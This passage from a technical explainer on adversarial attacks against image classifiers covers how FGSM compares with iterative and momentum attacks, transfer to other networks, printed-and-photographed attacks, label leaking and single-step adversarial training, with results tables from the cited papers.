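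These success rates are higher than those of Kurakin and colleagues. Dividing the accuracies in their table by clean accuracy suggests that FGSM fooled their network on about 52% of the images it had classified correctly, and the basic iterative method on about 67%. The attacks were nearly the same, so the difference probably comes from the trained weights, the images chosen or the code. Both teams found that one step fails on many images where several steps succeed, but the size of this difference in success rate depends on the implementation.

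### Why a larger step can do less harm

In the second row of the table, doubling ε from 8 to 16 unexpectedly weakened the attack, raising accuracy from 27.2% to 29.5%. With 50,000 test images, chance can hardly explain a difference of 2.3 points. Accuracy also rose on a deeper version of the network, from 30.0% to 31.6%.

When Dong and colleagues raised ε from 1 to 40 on Inception v3, FGSM's success rate fell at large ε, while the iterative attacks soon reached 100% and stayed there. The researchers attribute the fall to FGSM's assumption of linearity, which does not hold for large perturbations.

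A simple formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that moving every pixel a distance d in the FGSM direction changes the loss by

d − d²/8

For small d, the first term dominates and the loss rises by about d, as the linear approximation predicts. The second term then catches up. The loss peaks at d = 4, where it is 2 above its starting value. At d = 8 the gain is gone. At d = 16 the linear approximation predicts a rise of 16, but the formula gives a change of −16. (A real cross-entropy loss can't fall below zero, so the formula could hold over that whole distance only if the loss started at 16 or more.)

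FGSM with ε = 16 goes straight to d = 16 because it measures the slope only at the start. An iterative attack with a step size of 1 measures the slope again after each step. The slope is positive at d = 1, 2 and 3 and zero at d = 4, where the attack stops. With a step size of 1.5, the attack would move to 1.5, 3 and 4.5, where the slope is negative, and then alternate between 3 and 4.5. Either way, it ends near the peak and leaves most of the budget unused.

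In a real image, the best distance to move each pixel value varies and depends on how the other values change, but FGSM moves them all by ε. Iterative attacks can move some values by less than ε. Kurakin and colleagues observed this at ε = 32, where the iterative perturbations also looked finer than FGSM's.

Overshooting may also explain why FGSM's accuracy curve on Inception v3 is so flat. As ε grows, the step becomes long enough to fool the network on some images and too long on others, and the two effects roughly cancel in the average.

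A limit of ε also permits every smaller change, so the worst perturbation within the limit can't become less damaging as ε grows. If measured accuracy rises with ε, the attack has failed to find the most damaging perturbations. Carlini and colleagues' basic checks on an evaluation include whether the success rate rises with the perturbation budget and whether accuracy drops to the level of random guessing at high distortion. FGSM can fail the first check on an ordinary undefended network, so a dip in its success rate doesn't prove that a defence is masking gradients.

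### What happens at very small ε

The curve of Kurakin and colleagues starts at ε = 2, where most of the drop in accuracy has already happened. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) measured how much FGSM lowers the accuracy of various ImageNet networks at ε below 0.2 on the 0-to-255 scale. The drop was roughly proportional to ε, reached 10 to 25 percentage points at ε = 0.2, and levelled off at larger ε.

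Their explanation uses the scores a network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. The network's answer changes when another class's score exceeds that of the original top class. If the top class is ahead by 0.5 and the attack closes the gap by 2 for each unit of ε, the answer changes at ε = 0.25. The share of images with a gap below a small threshold is proportional to the threshold, so doubling a tiny ε fools the network on about twice as many images. Cubuk and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks and even in random scores. In more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with ε below 50, the first class to exceed the top class's score was the one that originally ranked second.

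On ImageNet, when ε is small, the accuracy removed by a single step towards the least likely class grows roughly with the square of ε, so doubling ε has about four times the effect. This growth is steeper than FGSM's, so the attack starts out weaker, but it has overtaken FGSM by ε = 2 in the results of Kurakin and colleagues.

A small enough FGSM step is guaranteed to raise the loss if the loss is smooth around the image and its gradient isn't zero. *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* (Dou, Osher and Wang, 2018) works out how small the step has to be for some common networks.

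For a model with one linear layer followed by softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities), FGSM provably never lowers the loss at any ε. The cross-entropy loss of such a model is convex, so its graph never goes below a tangent. The tangent at the original image rises by ε‖g‖₁ along the FGSM direction, so the loss rises by at least that much. The loss therefore can't follow a curve like d − d²/8, which falls below its starting tangent as soon as d increases from 0.

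A network with ReLU units behaves like this linear model as long as no unit switches between on and off. For a unit in the first layer, that is certain if

ε × (sum of the unit's absolute weights) < |the unit's input before ReLU|

If the unit's input is 0.02 and its absolute weights add up to 4, ε must be below 0.005 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 1.3 on the 0-to-255 scale. This condition must hold for every unit at once. A large network will have some units whose input is almost zero, and later layers can amplify the changes from earlier ones, so the range of ε this argument covers can be extremely small. Beyond that range, the loss usually keeps rising for a while, but this is not guaranteed. In a network built only from linear layers and ReLU units, overshooting happens because units switch on or off.

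The guarantee is about the loss, so the network's answer may stay the same. If FGSM lowers the probability of the true class from 0.99 to 0.98, the loss doubles from about 0.010 to about 0.020, but the image is still correctly classified. Dou and colleagues write that FGSM can fool any convolutional ReLU network within a specific regime, but they prove only that the loss doesn't fall.

### A reproducible example on MNIST

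Anyone can trace an FGSM curve on a small network in a few minutes. Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch programming library, provides the code and a trained MNIST network with two convolutional layers. It attacks the 10,000 test digits at seven values of ε on the 0-to-1 scale, with these results:

| ε (0-to-1 scale) | ε (0-to-255 scale) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
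| 0 | 0 | 99.12% |
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 96.05% |
| 0.10 | 25.5 | 87.43% |
| 0.15 | 38.25 | 71.08% |
| 0.20 | 51 | 48.59% |
| 0.25 | 63.75 | 27.18% |
| 0.30 | 76.5 | 14.11% |

This curve has a quite different shape from Inception's. Raising ε from 0 to 0.05 lowers accuracy by only 3 points, but raising it from 0.15 to 0.20 lowers it by more than 22, and the curve hasn't levelled off by 0.30. The perturbations start to show at 0.15 and are obvious at 0.30, although people can still read the digits. An ε that suits one dataset may therefore be far too large or too small for another.

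The table is also useful for checking an implementation, since several common mistakes would produce visibly different numbers.

### Settings that spoil a test

The most basic mistake is applying ε on the wrong pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8/255, the attack barely changes the image. If they run from 0 to 1 and ε is 8, every pixel value with a nonzero gradient becomes 0 or 1 after clipping.

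A less obvious version of this mistake comes from normalisation. Many networks take inputs that have been normalised by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A step of ε in normalised units changes the actual image by ε times the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.225, which is typical for ImageNet colour channels, a nominal ε of 8/255 is really 1.8/255.

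This error can be hard to notice with FGSM on ImageNet because accuracy changes so little as ε grows. In the results of Kurakin and colleagues, accuracy under FGSM differs by less than 3 points between ε = 2 and ε = 8, compared with more than 21 points under the iterative least-likely-class attack. The error would be easy to see on MNIST. The standard deviation of that dataset is 0.3081, so an intended ε of 0.3 would shrink to about 0.09, and the network in the tutorial would be nearly 90% accurate instead of 14%.

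Inkawhich avoids the problem by converting the normalised image back to the 0-to-1 scale, adding the perturbation, clipping, and normalising again. The gradient doesn't need converting, because dividing by a positive standard deviation doesn't change its signs.

Clipping also has to happen on the original scale. Clipping normalised MNIST values to the range from 0 to 1 turns black pixels dark grey (0.13 on the original scale) and white pixels mid-grey (0.44), so the white pixels change by 0.56, whatever the intended ε. Leaving out clipping creates values that no image file can hold, which can make the attack look stronger than it is.

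Rounding matters when an attacker has to save the result as an ordinary 8-bit image, whose values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. An ε of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale is 2.55 on the 0-to-255 scale. A pixel of 100 moves to 102.55 or 97.45, which round to 103 or 97, so the saved image exceeds the budget. Cutting off the decimals instead gives 102 or 97, which makes the image slightly darker on average. For FGSM, a whole-number ε on the 0-to-255 scale avoids both problems. If ε is below 0.5 on that scale, rounding removes the perturbation. The steep early part of the curve that Cubuk and colleagues measured therefore applies only to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers to the network.

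The label used to compute the loss can also change the result. Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label with the network's prediction, to avoid label leaking in networks trained on FGSM examples. For an undefended network, the choice matters only for images it already misclassifies, about 22% for Inception v3. Using the true label pushes these images further from the right answer, while using the predicted label pushes them away from a wrong one, which sometimes restores the right answer and makes the network look slightly more robust. Testing only on images the network classifies correctly removes the difference, because the two labels are the same for those images.

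Finally, a test at a single ε can be misleading even if it is set up correctly. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) compared 16 models, most of them with defences, and found that the ranking could depend on ε. At ε = 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with TRADES was more accurate under white-box attacks than one trained with a PGD-based method, but at ε = 0.15 it was less accurate.

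The dataset can also affect how accuracy changes with ε. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) tested image compression as a defence for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer against FGSM, its iterative version and PGD. On a ten-class selection of ImageNet images, accuracy with the effective defences stayed almost constant as ε increased. On 1,000 images from the full set of classes, accuracy declined more noticeably with ε under all three attacks.

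Carlini and colleagues advise plotting the success rate against ε and extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image. FGSM may never reach 100% within a sensible range of ε, as with Inception v3, so following this advice also requires a stronger attack.

### Searching for the best ε

Testing FGSM at many values of ε takes little extra computation. The signs of the gradient at the original image don't depend on ε, so a tester can compute them once, with one forward and one backward pass, and then test each ε with one more forward pass. Testing twenty values takes 22 passes per image, about as many as 11 steps of PGD at a single ε.

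The same trick fixes overshooting. For each image, the tester can count the attack as successful at a given ε if any step of that size or smaller fooled the network. The success rate then can't fall as ε grows.

Dong, Fu and colleagues built their curves by using a binary search to find the smallest ε at which the attack fools the network on each image. A binary search repeatedly tries the middle of a range and keeps the half that should contain the answer. It can fail when FGSM overshoots. Suppose a perturbation of size ε changes the loss by ε − ε²/8, and the network's answer changes once the loss has risen by 1.5. FGSM then works only for ε between 2 and 6. A search from 0 to 16 tries 8 first, fails, and moves to the upper half, where no value works. The supplement to the conference version, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020), describes a procedure for FGSM that begins with a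 line search, which tries values one after another. If the steps are small enough, the line search finds the range that works, and the binary search can then refine the answer.

Even with the best ε for each image, FGSM is weaker than an iterative attack. On an undefended ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues report that the median perturbation needed to fool the network was 0.005 with FGSM and 0.002 with the basic iterative method, on a 0-to-1 scale. At a fixed ε of 8/255, FGSM reduced the network's accuracy from 92.6% to 21.6%, while the iterative attack reduced it to 0.0%. Choosing the right ε keeps FGSM from going too far, but the method still moves every pixel by the same amount in a direction fixed at the start.

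*SORA* (2026), an adversarial training method, also adjusts the length of the single step, using an estimate of the best step size that it updates during training.

### Replacing the sign

Other variants keep ε fixed and change the direction. The usual complaint about the sign function, which *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, repeats, is that it throws away the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, describe the result as a bias, because the perturbation no longer points the same way as the gradient. The angle between the two satisfies

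cos(angle) = ‖g‖₁ / (√n · ‖g‖₂)

where n is the number of input values and ‖g‖₂ is the gradient's Euclidean length. For a gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.01), the angle is about 40 degrees. It is zero only if all the entries have the same absolute size.

Under the linear approximation, the sign is the best choice for a single white-box step with an ℓ∞ limit, so this angle isn't a defect there. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) cites earlier experiments in which the signed gradient clearly outperformed the raw gradient in one-step attacks.

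Kurakin and colleagues list a one-step variant that scales the raw gradient to a Euclidean length of ε. A fair comparison with FGSM has to account for the size of the step. At ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, the variant's perturbation has a length of 16, while an FGSM perturbation on a 299-by-299 colour image has a length of about 8,290, because each of the 268,203 values can change by 16. Dong, Liao and colleagues correct for this in their own tests of Euclidean attacks by multiplying the limit by the square root of the number of values.

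The case for dropping the sign is stronger when the attack takes many steps or has to work on another model. Cheng and colleagues replace the sign with a corrected version of the gradient, which adds almost no computation. In untargeted attacks on models whose weights the attacker can't see, they report improvements of 9.5% on average and 27.5% at most over the signed versions. *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) keeps the sign of each gradient entry but sets the size of the change according to the logarithm of the entry's absolute value, so large entries produce larger changes than small ones without making the small ones negligible.

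*Rethinking PGD Attack* and *Beyond Vulnerabilities* both discuss iterative attacks that use the raw gradient. One such attack, raw gradient descent, removes the sign and restates the problem without a constraint on the perturbation, so small gradient entries can keep contributing over many steps.

*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) proposes an attack that gives each input value its own step size. One version uses AdaGrad, an optimiser that divides each gradient entry by the square root of the sum of its past and current squares. On the first step, the sum contains only the entry's own square, so the division leaves just the sign (apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero). The first step is therefore essentially an FGSM step, but later steps differ because each value has its own history of gradients. The changes can exceed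 ε, so the attack projects the image back into the permitted range after every step. The paper also presents an adaptive extension of PGD that is guaranteed to converge. These benefits depend on computing more than one gradient, so they don't help an attacker who can take only one step.

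## Attacks carried to other models and through a camera

An attacker often can't compute gradients on the target network because its weights are secret, or can't control its exact pixel values because its input comes from a camera. In the first case, a perturbation computed on another network has to work on the target. In the second, it has to still work after being photographed. Iterative attacks did far more damage than FGSM when the attacker had full access to an ImageNet network. But when Kurakin and colleagues tried the same attacks in 2016 on other networks and on photographs of printed images, FGSM's single coarse step often did better.

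### Two measures of transfer

For *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues trained four undefended ImageNet networks from scratch. Two were Inception v3 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. The third was an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and the fourth was an Inception v4. For each attack, they used one network's gradients to perturb 1,000 random test images, with ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, and tested all four networks on the perturbed images.

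Their main measure, the transfer rate, covers only images on which the attack worked against the source network, meaning that the source classified the clean image correctly and the attacked one wrongly. It is the share of those images that the target network also gets wrong, whichever wrong class it chooses. Their other measure is the target's error rate on all 1,000 attacked images. The results from the first copy of Inception v3 to the second were:

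| Measure | FGSM | Basic iterative | Iterative, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| Target's error rate on all images | 52% | 51% | 32% |
| Source's error rate on all images | 65% | 78% | 100% |

FGSM leads the basic iterative method by 10 points on the first measure and by only 1 on the second. The lead shrinks mostly because FGSM fooled the source model, Inception v3, on fewer images, although its successes were more likely to transfer. Inception v3 misclassifies about 220 of 1,000 clean images. Subtracting these from its errors under attack leaves about 430 images on which FGSM worked, 560 for the basic iterative method and 780 for the least-likely-class attack. Multiplying by the transfer rates gives about 240, 260 and 100 images that fooled both networks.

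The target also makes about 220 mistakes without any attack. Adding these gives rough error rates of 46%, 48% and 32%, close to the measured ones. The remaining 6 points of FGSM's error rate probably come from images that fooled the target but not the source. The least-likely-class attack had almost no such images, because it fooled the source on nearly every image. Its error rate of 32% is only about 10 points above the target's error rate on clean images.

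The transfer rate is the more relevant measure for an attacker who can choose images and test them on a substitute network first, while the error rate is more relevant for one who has to attack the images it is given. The transfer rate is also harder to interpret because it counts only images that fooled the first network. Images that the fast gradient sign method gets misclassified in one crude step may be easy to attack on any network, whereas the iterative method also succeeds on harder images.

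FGSM has the higher transfer rate in all 12 combinations of different source and target, by 15 points on average. It also has the higher error rate in all 12, but by less than 5 points on average. The difference between the attacks is clearer on a stricter test, which counts an answer as wrong only if the true class is missing from the network's five highest-scoring classes. For the two copies of Inception v3, the target's error rate on this test was 28% under FGSM, 17% under the basic iterative method and 12% under the least-likely-class attack.

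A larger ε improves transfer to the target model even when it barely strengthens the attack on the source model. When ε rose from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source grew by less than 1% for each attack, while the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that "single-step attacks are the best for mounting black-box attacks", meaning attacks without access to the target's weights.

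### Printed and photographed

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* describes a different kind of transfer, in which the same network classifies a photograph of the attacked image. Kurakin and colleagues computed perturbations for Inception v3, printed clean and attacked images on an office printer, and photographed the pages with a mobile phone. They used normal indoor light, deliberately did not control the angle or distance precisely, and did not try to adapt the perturbations to the camera. Codes in the corners of each page let software straighten the photograph and crop out each picture.

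They measured the damage with a destruction rate:

destruction rate = (successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly after the photograph) / (all successful adversarial images)

An attack counts as successful if the network classified the clean image correctly and the attacked file wrongly. A rate of 0% means that every successful attack survived, and 100% means that none did.

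Each combination of attack and ε used 102 images, less the few that Kurakin and colleagues discarded when the software couldn't find the corner codes. In one version of the test they chose the images at random. In the other they preselected images that the network classified correctly when clean and wrongly, with at least 80% confidence, when attacked. The true class also had to be missing from the top five for the attacked file. The destruction rates were:

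| Images | ε (0-to-255 scale) | FGSM | Basic iterative | Iterative, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preselected | 2 | 49.5% | 80.8% | 93.1% |
| Preselected | 4 | 32.4% | 77.5% | 91.9% |
| Preselected | 8 | 14.6% | 64.7% | 88.9% |
| Preselected | 16 | 5.1% | 60.0% | 87.5% |
| Random | 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |

At ε = 16, photographing the images undid about 5 of every 100 preselected FGSM attacks, compared with 60 of every 100 for the basic iterative method. That gap is too large to be due to chance, even with only about 100 images per condition. At ε = 2, where few people would notice the perturbation, photographing the images undid half of the FGSM attacks, so their durability depends on ε.

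A low destruction rate is of little use if the attack rarely succeeded before the images were photographed. For random images at ε = 16, the network's accuracy on the attacked files was 36.3% under FGSM, 28.4% under the basic iterative method and 1.0% under the least-likely-class attack. On the photographs, accuracy was 36.4%, 49.0% and 60.0%, so the order of the attacks reversed. The difference between FGSM and the basic iterative method is uncertain because each condition used its own small sample, but the least-likely-class attack clearly lost most of its effect. Photography alone also caused errors, lowering accuracy on the clean images in the FGSM sample from 85.3% to 79.8%.

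At ε = 16, preselection lowered FGSM's destruction rate but raised it for both iterative attacks. The iterative images that fooled the network most confidently were thus unusually fragile. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks often reach high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" of pixel values, which printing and photography disturb.

They then tested simpler changes separately, on 1,000 images at ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative attacks and less than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80–90% of the iterative attacks. FGSM's perturbations were again the most durable. The camera therefore probably undid attacks mainly by losing fine detail.

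Kurakin and colleagues also showed printed images to a phone app that ran a different network, and the app misclassified some of the adversarial ones. This was a demonstration, and they did not measure a success rate.

### Why more steps can transfer less well

The usual explanation is an analogy with overfitting. A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. An iterative attack may similarly use details of the source network that the target doesn't share. Kurakin and colleagues offered this as one possible explanation but did not test it.

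In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong and colleagues treat the perturbation as the thing being trained and the source network as its training data. FGSM "underfits" because its linear approximation misses much of the network's behaviour. The basic iterative method, which they and most later researchers call I-FGSM, "overfits" because it climbs to a nearby peak in the source network's loss. Another network may not share that peak, even if its decision boundaries around the image are similar.

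Their success rates also avoid the selection problem because they cover the same images for every attack. FGSM still transferred better than the basic iterative method in 10 of 12 combinations of undefended networks, with ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, for example, FGSM had a success rate of 28.2% and the basic iterative method 22.8%. The basic iterative method's success against other networks gradually declined as they increased the number of steps from 1 to 10.

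Results from attacking several networks at once also support the overfitting explanation. Dong and colleagues averaged the class scores of three networks, computed perturbations against the average, and tested them on a fourth network, Inception v3. FGSM's success rate was 45.7%, compared with at most 35.0% when it used one of the three networks alone. The basic iterative method's rate rose from at most 37.8% to 72.1%, and FGSM's lead disappeared even though the iterative method still took its steps in the same way. If the iterative method had been overfitting to a single network, using more networks should help it more than FGSM, just as more training data helps a model that overfits.

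Perturbation size may also matter, because steps in an iterative attack can cancel. With 20 steps of size 1, a pixel value that goes up 15 times and down 5 times changes by only 10, compared with 16 under FGSM, and a camera may blur away the smaller change more easily. Dong and colleagues say their own attack may also transfer better because its perturbations have greater Euclidean length. Tests that match only ε can't separate this effect from overfitting.

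In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-50 with the basic iterative method at ε = 16/255 and tested the images on Inception v3. Success peaked at 37.1% with two steps and fell to 15.5% with twenty. They attribute part of this drop to the signed steps. A signed step moves a value by α however small its gradient entry gᵢ is, which is equivalent to following the raw gradient with a step size of α/|gᵢ|. Near a peak in the loss, gᵢ shrinks, so this effective step size grows when it should shrink, and the attack can oscillate around the peak instead of settling.

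Their remedy prevents each value's effective step size from growing during the attack. When added to an iterative attack with momentum, it raised the success rate from 36.3% to 41.3% for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, but only from 12.5% to 13.4% for those transferred from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer. Poor step sizes may therefore explain some of the drop in success when attacks are transferred, though the small gain on the transformer suggests that differences between networks matter too.

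### Momentum ends FGSM's lead

The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes one line of the basic iterative method. Each step follows the sign of a running total of gradients instead of the sign of the latest gradient. Starting from x₀ = x and v₀ = 0, it repeats two updates:

vₜ₊₁ = μvₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(vₜ₊₁)

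Here v is the running total, and the decay factor μ sets how much of the old total to keep. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute entries stops one step from dominating just because its gradient is large. With T steps, α is ε/T, so the perturbation can't exceed ε. The method reduces to the basic iterative method when μ is 0 and to FGSM when T is 1.

Suppose one pixel value has normalised gradients of 5, −2, −1 and 4 (in arbitrary units) over four steps, with ε = 16 and α = 4. The basic iterative method moves the value up, down, down and up, which returns it to where it started. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 follows the sign of the running total, which is 5, 3, 2 and then 6, so it moves the value up four times and reaches the limit of 16. In a real attack, the gradients would also differ between the two methods because they produce different intermediate images.

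Dong and colleagues found that attacks transferred best with μ at about 1. With ten steps, MI-FGSM perturbations computed on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 48.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% for FGSM, and still fooled Inception v3 on every image. MI-FGSM beat both older attacks in all 12 combinations of undefended networks. When Inception v3 was left out, perturbations computed on the three other networks fooled it 87.9% of the time. Dong and colleagues used MI-FGSM on groups of networks to win both attack contests at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference.

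Successive perturbations pointed in more similar directions under MI-FGSM than under the basic iterative method, which supports their explanation that momentum carries the attack past peaks specific to the source model.

### Where FGSM ranks in 2026

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. For most of the untargeted tests, they computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps for iterative attacks. They then tested the perturbed images on the ResNet-50, seven other undefended networks and five defences.

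FGSM's average success rate of 30.3% puts it 26th of the 27 attacks in the gradient-based category, ahead of only the basic iterative method. Those averages include the source network, where iterative attacks succeed almost every time. Leaving it out shows transfer alone:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Average, all 13 targets | Average without the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 30.3% | 28.7% |
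| Basic iterative method | 10 | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | about 210 | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| MEF | about 200 | 77.5% | 75.7% |

When the source model is excluded, FGSM rises to 24th. It also beats the basic iterative method on all 12 remaining targets, so the 2016 finding still holds for the two attacks it compared. The benchmark's success rates include errors on clean images, so they all somewhat overstate the attacks' effect.

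MI-FGSM beats FGSM on 11 of the 12. The exception is DiffPure, a defence that uses an image-generating model to clean the input before classifying it. FGSM succeeds against it on 15.8% of images, MI-FGSM on 13.3% and the basic iterative method on 8.7%. FGSM's coarser perturbation survives the processing slightly better, as it does with the camera.

FGSM transfers poorly between different kinds of network. Its success rate is 54.6% on VGG-16, another convolutional network, but only 11.9% on the vision transformer ViT. The MEF attack reaches 95.3% and 68.4% on the same two networks.

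The stronger attacks owe much of their success to extra gradients. VMI-FGSM corrects each momentum step using gradients from nearby images, usually 20 in the settings listed in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025). Qiu, Duan and colleagues designed MEF, the best gradient-based attack in the benchmark, to find flat peaks in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (2024). At each step, MEF picks 20 random points around the current image, moves each a little towards lower loss, and averages the gradients there. It chooses these moves using earlier gradients, so they require no further passes through the network.

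A flat peak is a region where the loss stays high at all nearby points. If another network's loss surface is slightly different, a perturbation on a narrow peak may fail, while one in the middle of a flat peak should still work. Qiu and colleagues find that flatter peaks are associated with better transfer, but say that the theory behind this remains underexplored.

Attacks that change the input work even better than those that sample around it. The most successful attack in these tests, OPS, has an average success rate of 91.2% across the 13 targets. It applies random transformations and perturbations to the image while computing gradients, so the attack is less likely to depend on exact pixel positions in one network. Wang and colleagues caution that many recent attacks get their results by evaluating gradients on many copies of an image, and they urge researchers to report the added computation.

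A transfer attacker needs to perturb each image only once and usually has the resources for that computation. FGSM remains useful when there is time to compute only one gradient, or as a baseline that a new transfer attack should beat.

Attacks intended for cameras also stopped relying on coarse perturbations to remain effective. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) describes expectation over transformation, in which the attacker optimises a perturbation to work on average over many versions of the image. These versions simulate likely real-world changes, such as rotation or darkening. Later researchers applied the same idea to patches, which confine the perturbation to one part of the scene.

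## ImageNet classifiers trained on single-step attacks

FGSM takes little computation, which matters most in adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues adversarially trained a network with it on MNIST in 2014. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 networks on ImageNet using several single-step attacks. Some of these networks were almost as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones, and one was more accurate on attacked images. Both results made the networks look more robust than they were, for different reasons.

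Each training batch contained 32 images. Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 of them with attacked versions, computed from the network's current weights, and minimised

loss = (sum of losses on clean images + 0.3 × sum of losses on attacked images) / (16 + 0.3 × 16)

They drew a new ε between 0 and 16 (on the 0-to-255 pixel scale) for each image, with small values more likely than large ones, because networks trained at a single ε became robust only at that ε. Such robustness is of little use, since an attacker allowed a perturbation of 16 can also choose 8.

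### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained one network on FGSM examples and another on a single step towards the least likely class, then tested each under the attack it had trained on:

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

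The FGSM-trained network was 12 percentage points more accurate on images attacked with FGSM at ε = 8 than on clean images. The attack must therefore have corrected at least 6,000 mistakes, more than half of those the network made on the 50,000 clean validation images.

FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation can reveal that label. For logistic regression, FGSM adds one pattern to every 3 and its negative to every 7, so anyone who recognised the pattern could name the digit without looking at the digit itself. The pattern varies from image to image in a deep network, but Kurakin and colleagues believe that a single step is still predictable enough for the network to learn to recognise it. They call this label leaking, and they define a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image when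 the attack doesn't use that label.

The effect vanished when the attack didn't use the true label. It also vanished under iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues then retested the FGSM-trained MNIST network from 2014 and found that it had leaked 79 labels out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leaks removed.

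For testing, the remedy is to compute the gradient with the network's predicted class, or to step towards another class chosen without using the true label. For training, Kurakin and colleagues recommend the least likely class or a random one. Training with the predicted class hardly helped. Under FGSM at ε = 16, a network trained that way was 40.0% accurate, compared with 36.7% for an undefended network and 72.2% for one trained with the least likely class. This is puzzling because the predicted and true classes are the same for most images.

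*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) objects that training needs strong attacks, and that FGSM with the true label does more damage than the least-likely-class and random-class versions. The paper therefore trains on FGSM despite label leaking. On ImageNet, however, one step towards the least likely class did more damage to an undefended Inception v3 than FGSM did.

Generating the training attacks without the true label may not be enough, either. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) trained a 110-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 with the least-likely-class step as the only attack. Its accuracy was 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% under FGSM at ε = 16, but the basic iterative method reduced it to 9.2% at ε = 4.

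Na and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, which doesn't require the network to recognise any pattern. They compared the gradient at each clean image with the gradient at points along the FGSM direction. For ε between about 1 and 3, the two were slightly negatively correlated. Moving further in the original direction from there lowers the loss, which pushes the image back towards its true class.

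The advice about testing holds under both explanations. If the tester uses the predicted class, a reversed gradient favours that class, right or wrong, so it can't systematically correct the network's mistakes.

### The same attack in smaller steps

Training on the least likely class seemed to solve the problem. In the main experiment, this network was 73.9% accurate under its training attack at ε = 16, and its accuracy on clean images was only 0.8 points below an undefended network's. Kurakin and colleagues then tested it with iterative attacks:

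| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | Undefended network, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% | 25.9% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

At ε = 16, splitting the single step into 20 smaller ones reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 73.9% to 1.5%. The undefended network's accuracy under the same 20-step attack was less than one percentage point lower. Under the basic iterative method, the trained network was slightly less accurate than the undefended one.

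Larger networks did better under single-step attacks. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the number of filters in each convolution, accuracy under these attacks came close to clean accuracy, but no network came close under iterative attacks. Training on iterative examples took much more computation, and they found no benefit from it. They suggested that robustness to so many perturbations might need much larger models.

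They still thought this training offered some protection. Iterative perturbations transfer poorly between undefended networks, so an attacker without access to the weights would have to rely on single-step attacks, which the trained network seemed to resist. This argument depends on the trained network resisting single-step perturbations computed on other models as well as it resists those computed on itself.

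### Two ways to a low training loss

That assumption is false, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Their explanation begins with what single-step training minimises, which is the average of

L(x_FGSM, y)

where x_FGSM is the image that FGSM produces from the network's current gradient. A sufficiently flexible network can make this loss small in two very different ways. In the first, the network is robust:

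L(x_FGSM, y) ≈ max L(x + δ, y) ≈ 0

where the maximum covers every perturbation δ within the budget. In the second, FGSM fails to find the damaging perturbations:

L(x_FGSM, y) ≪ max L(x + δ, y)

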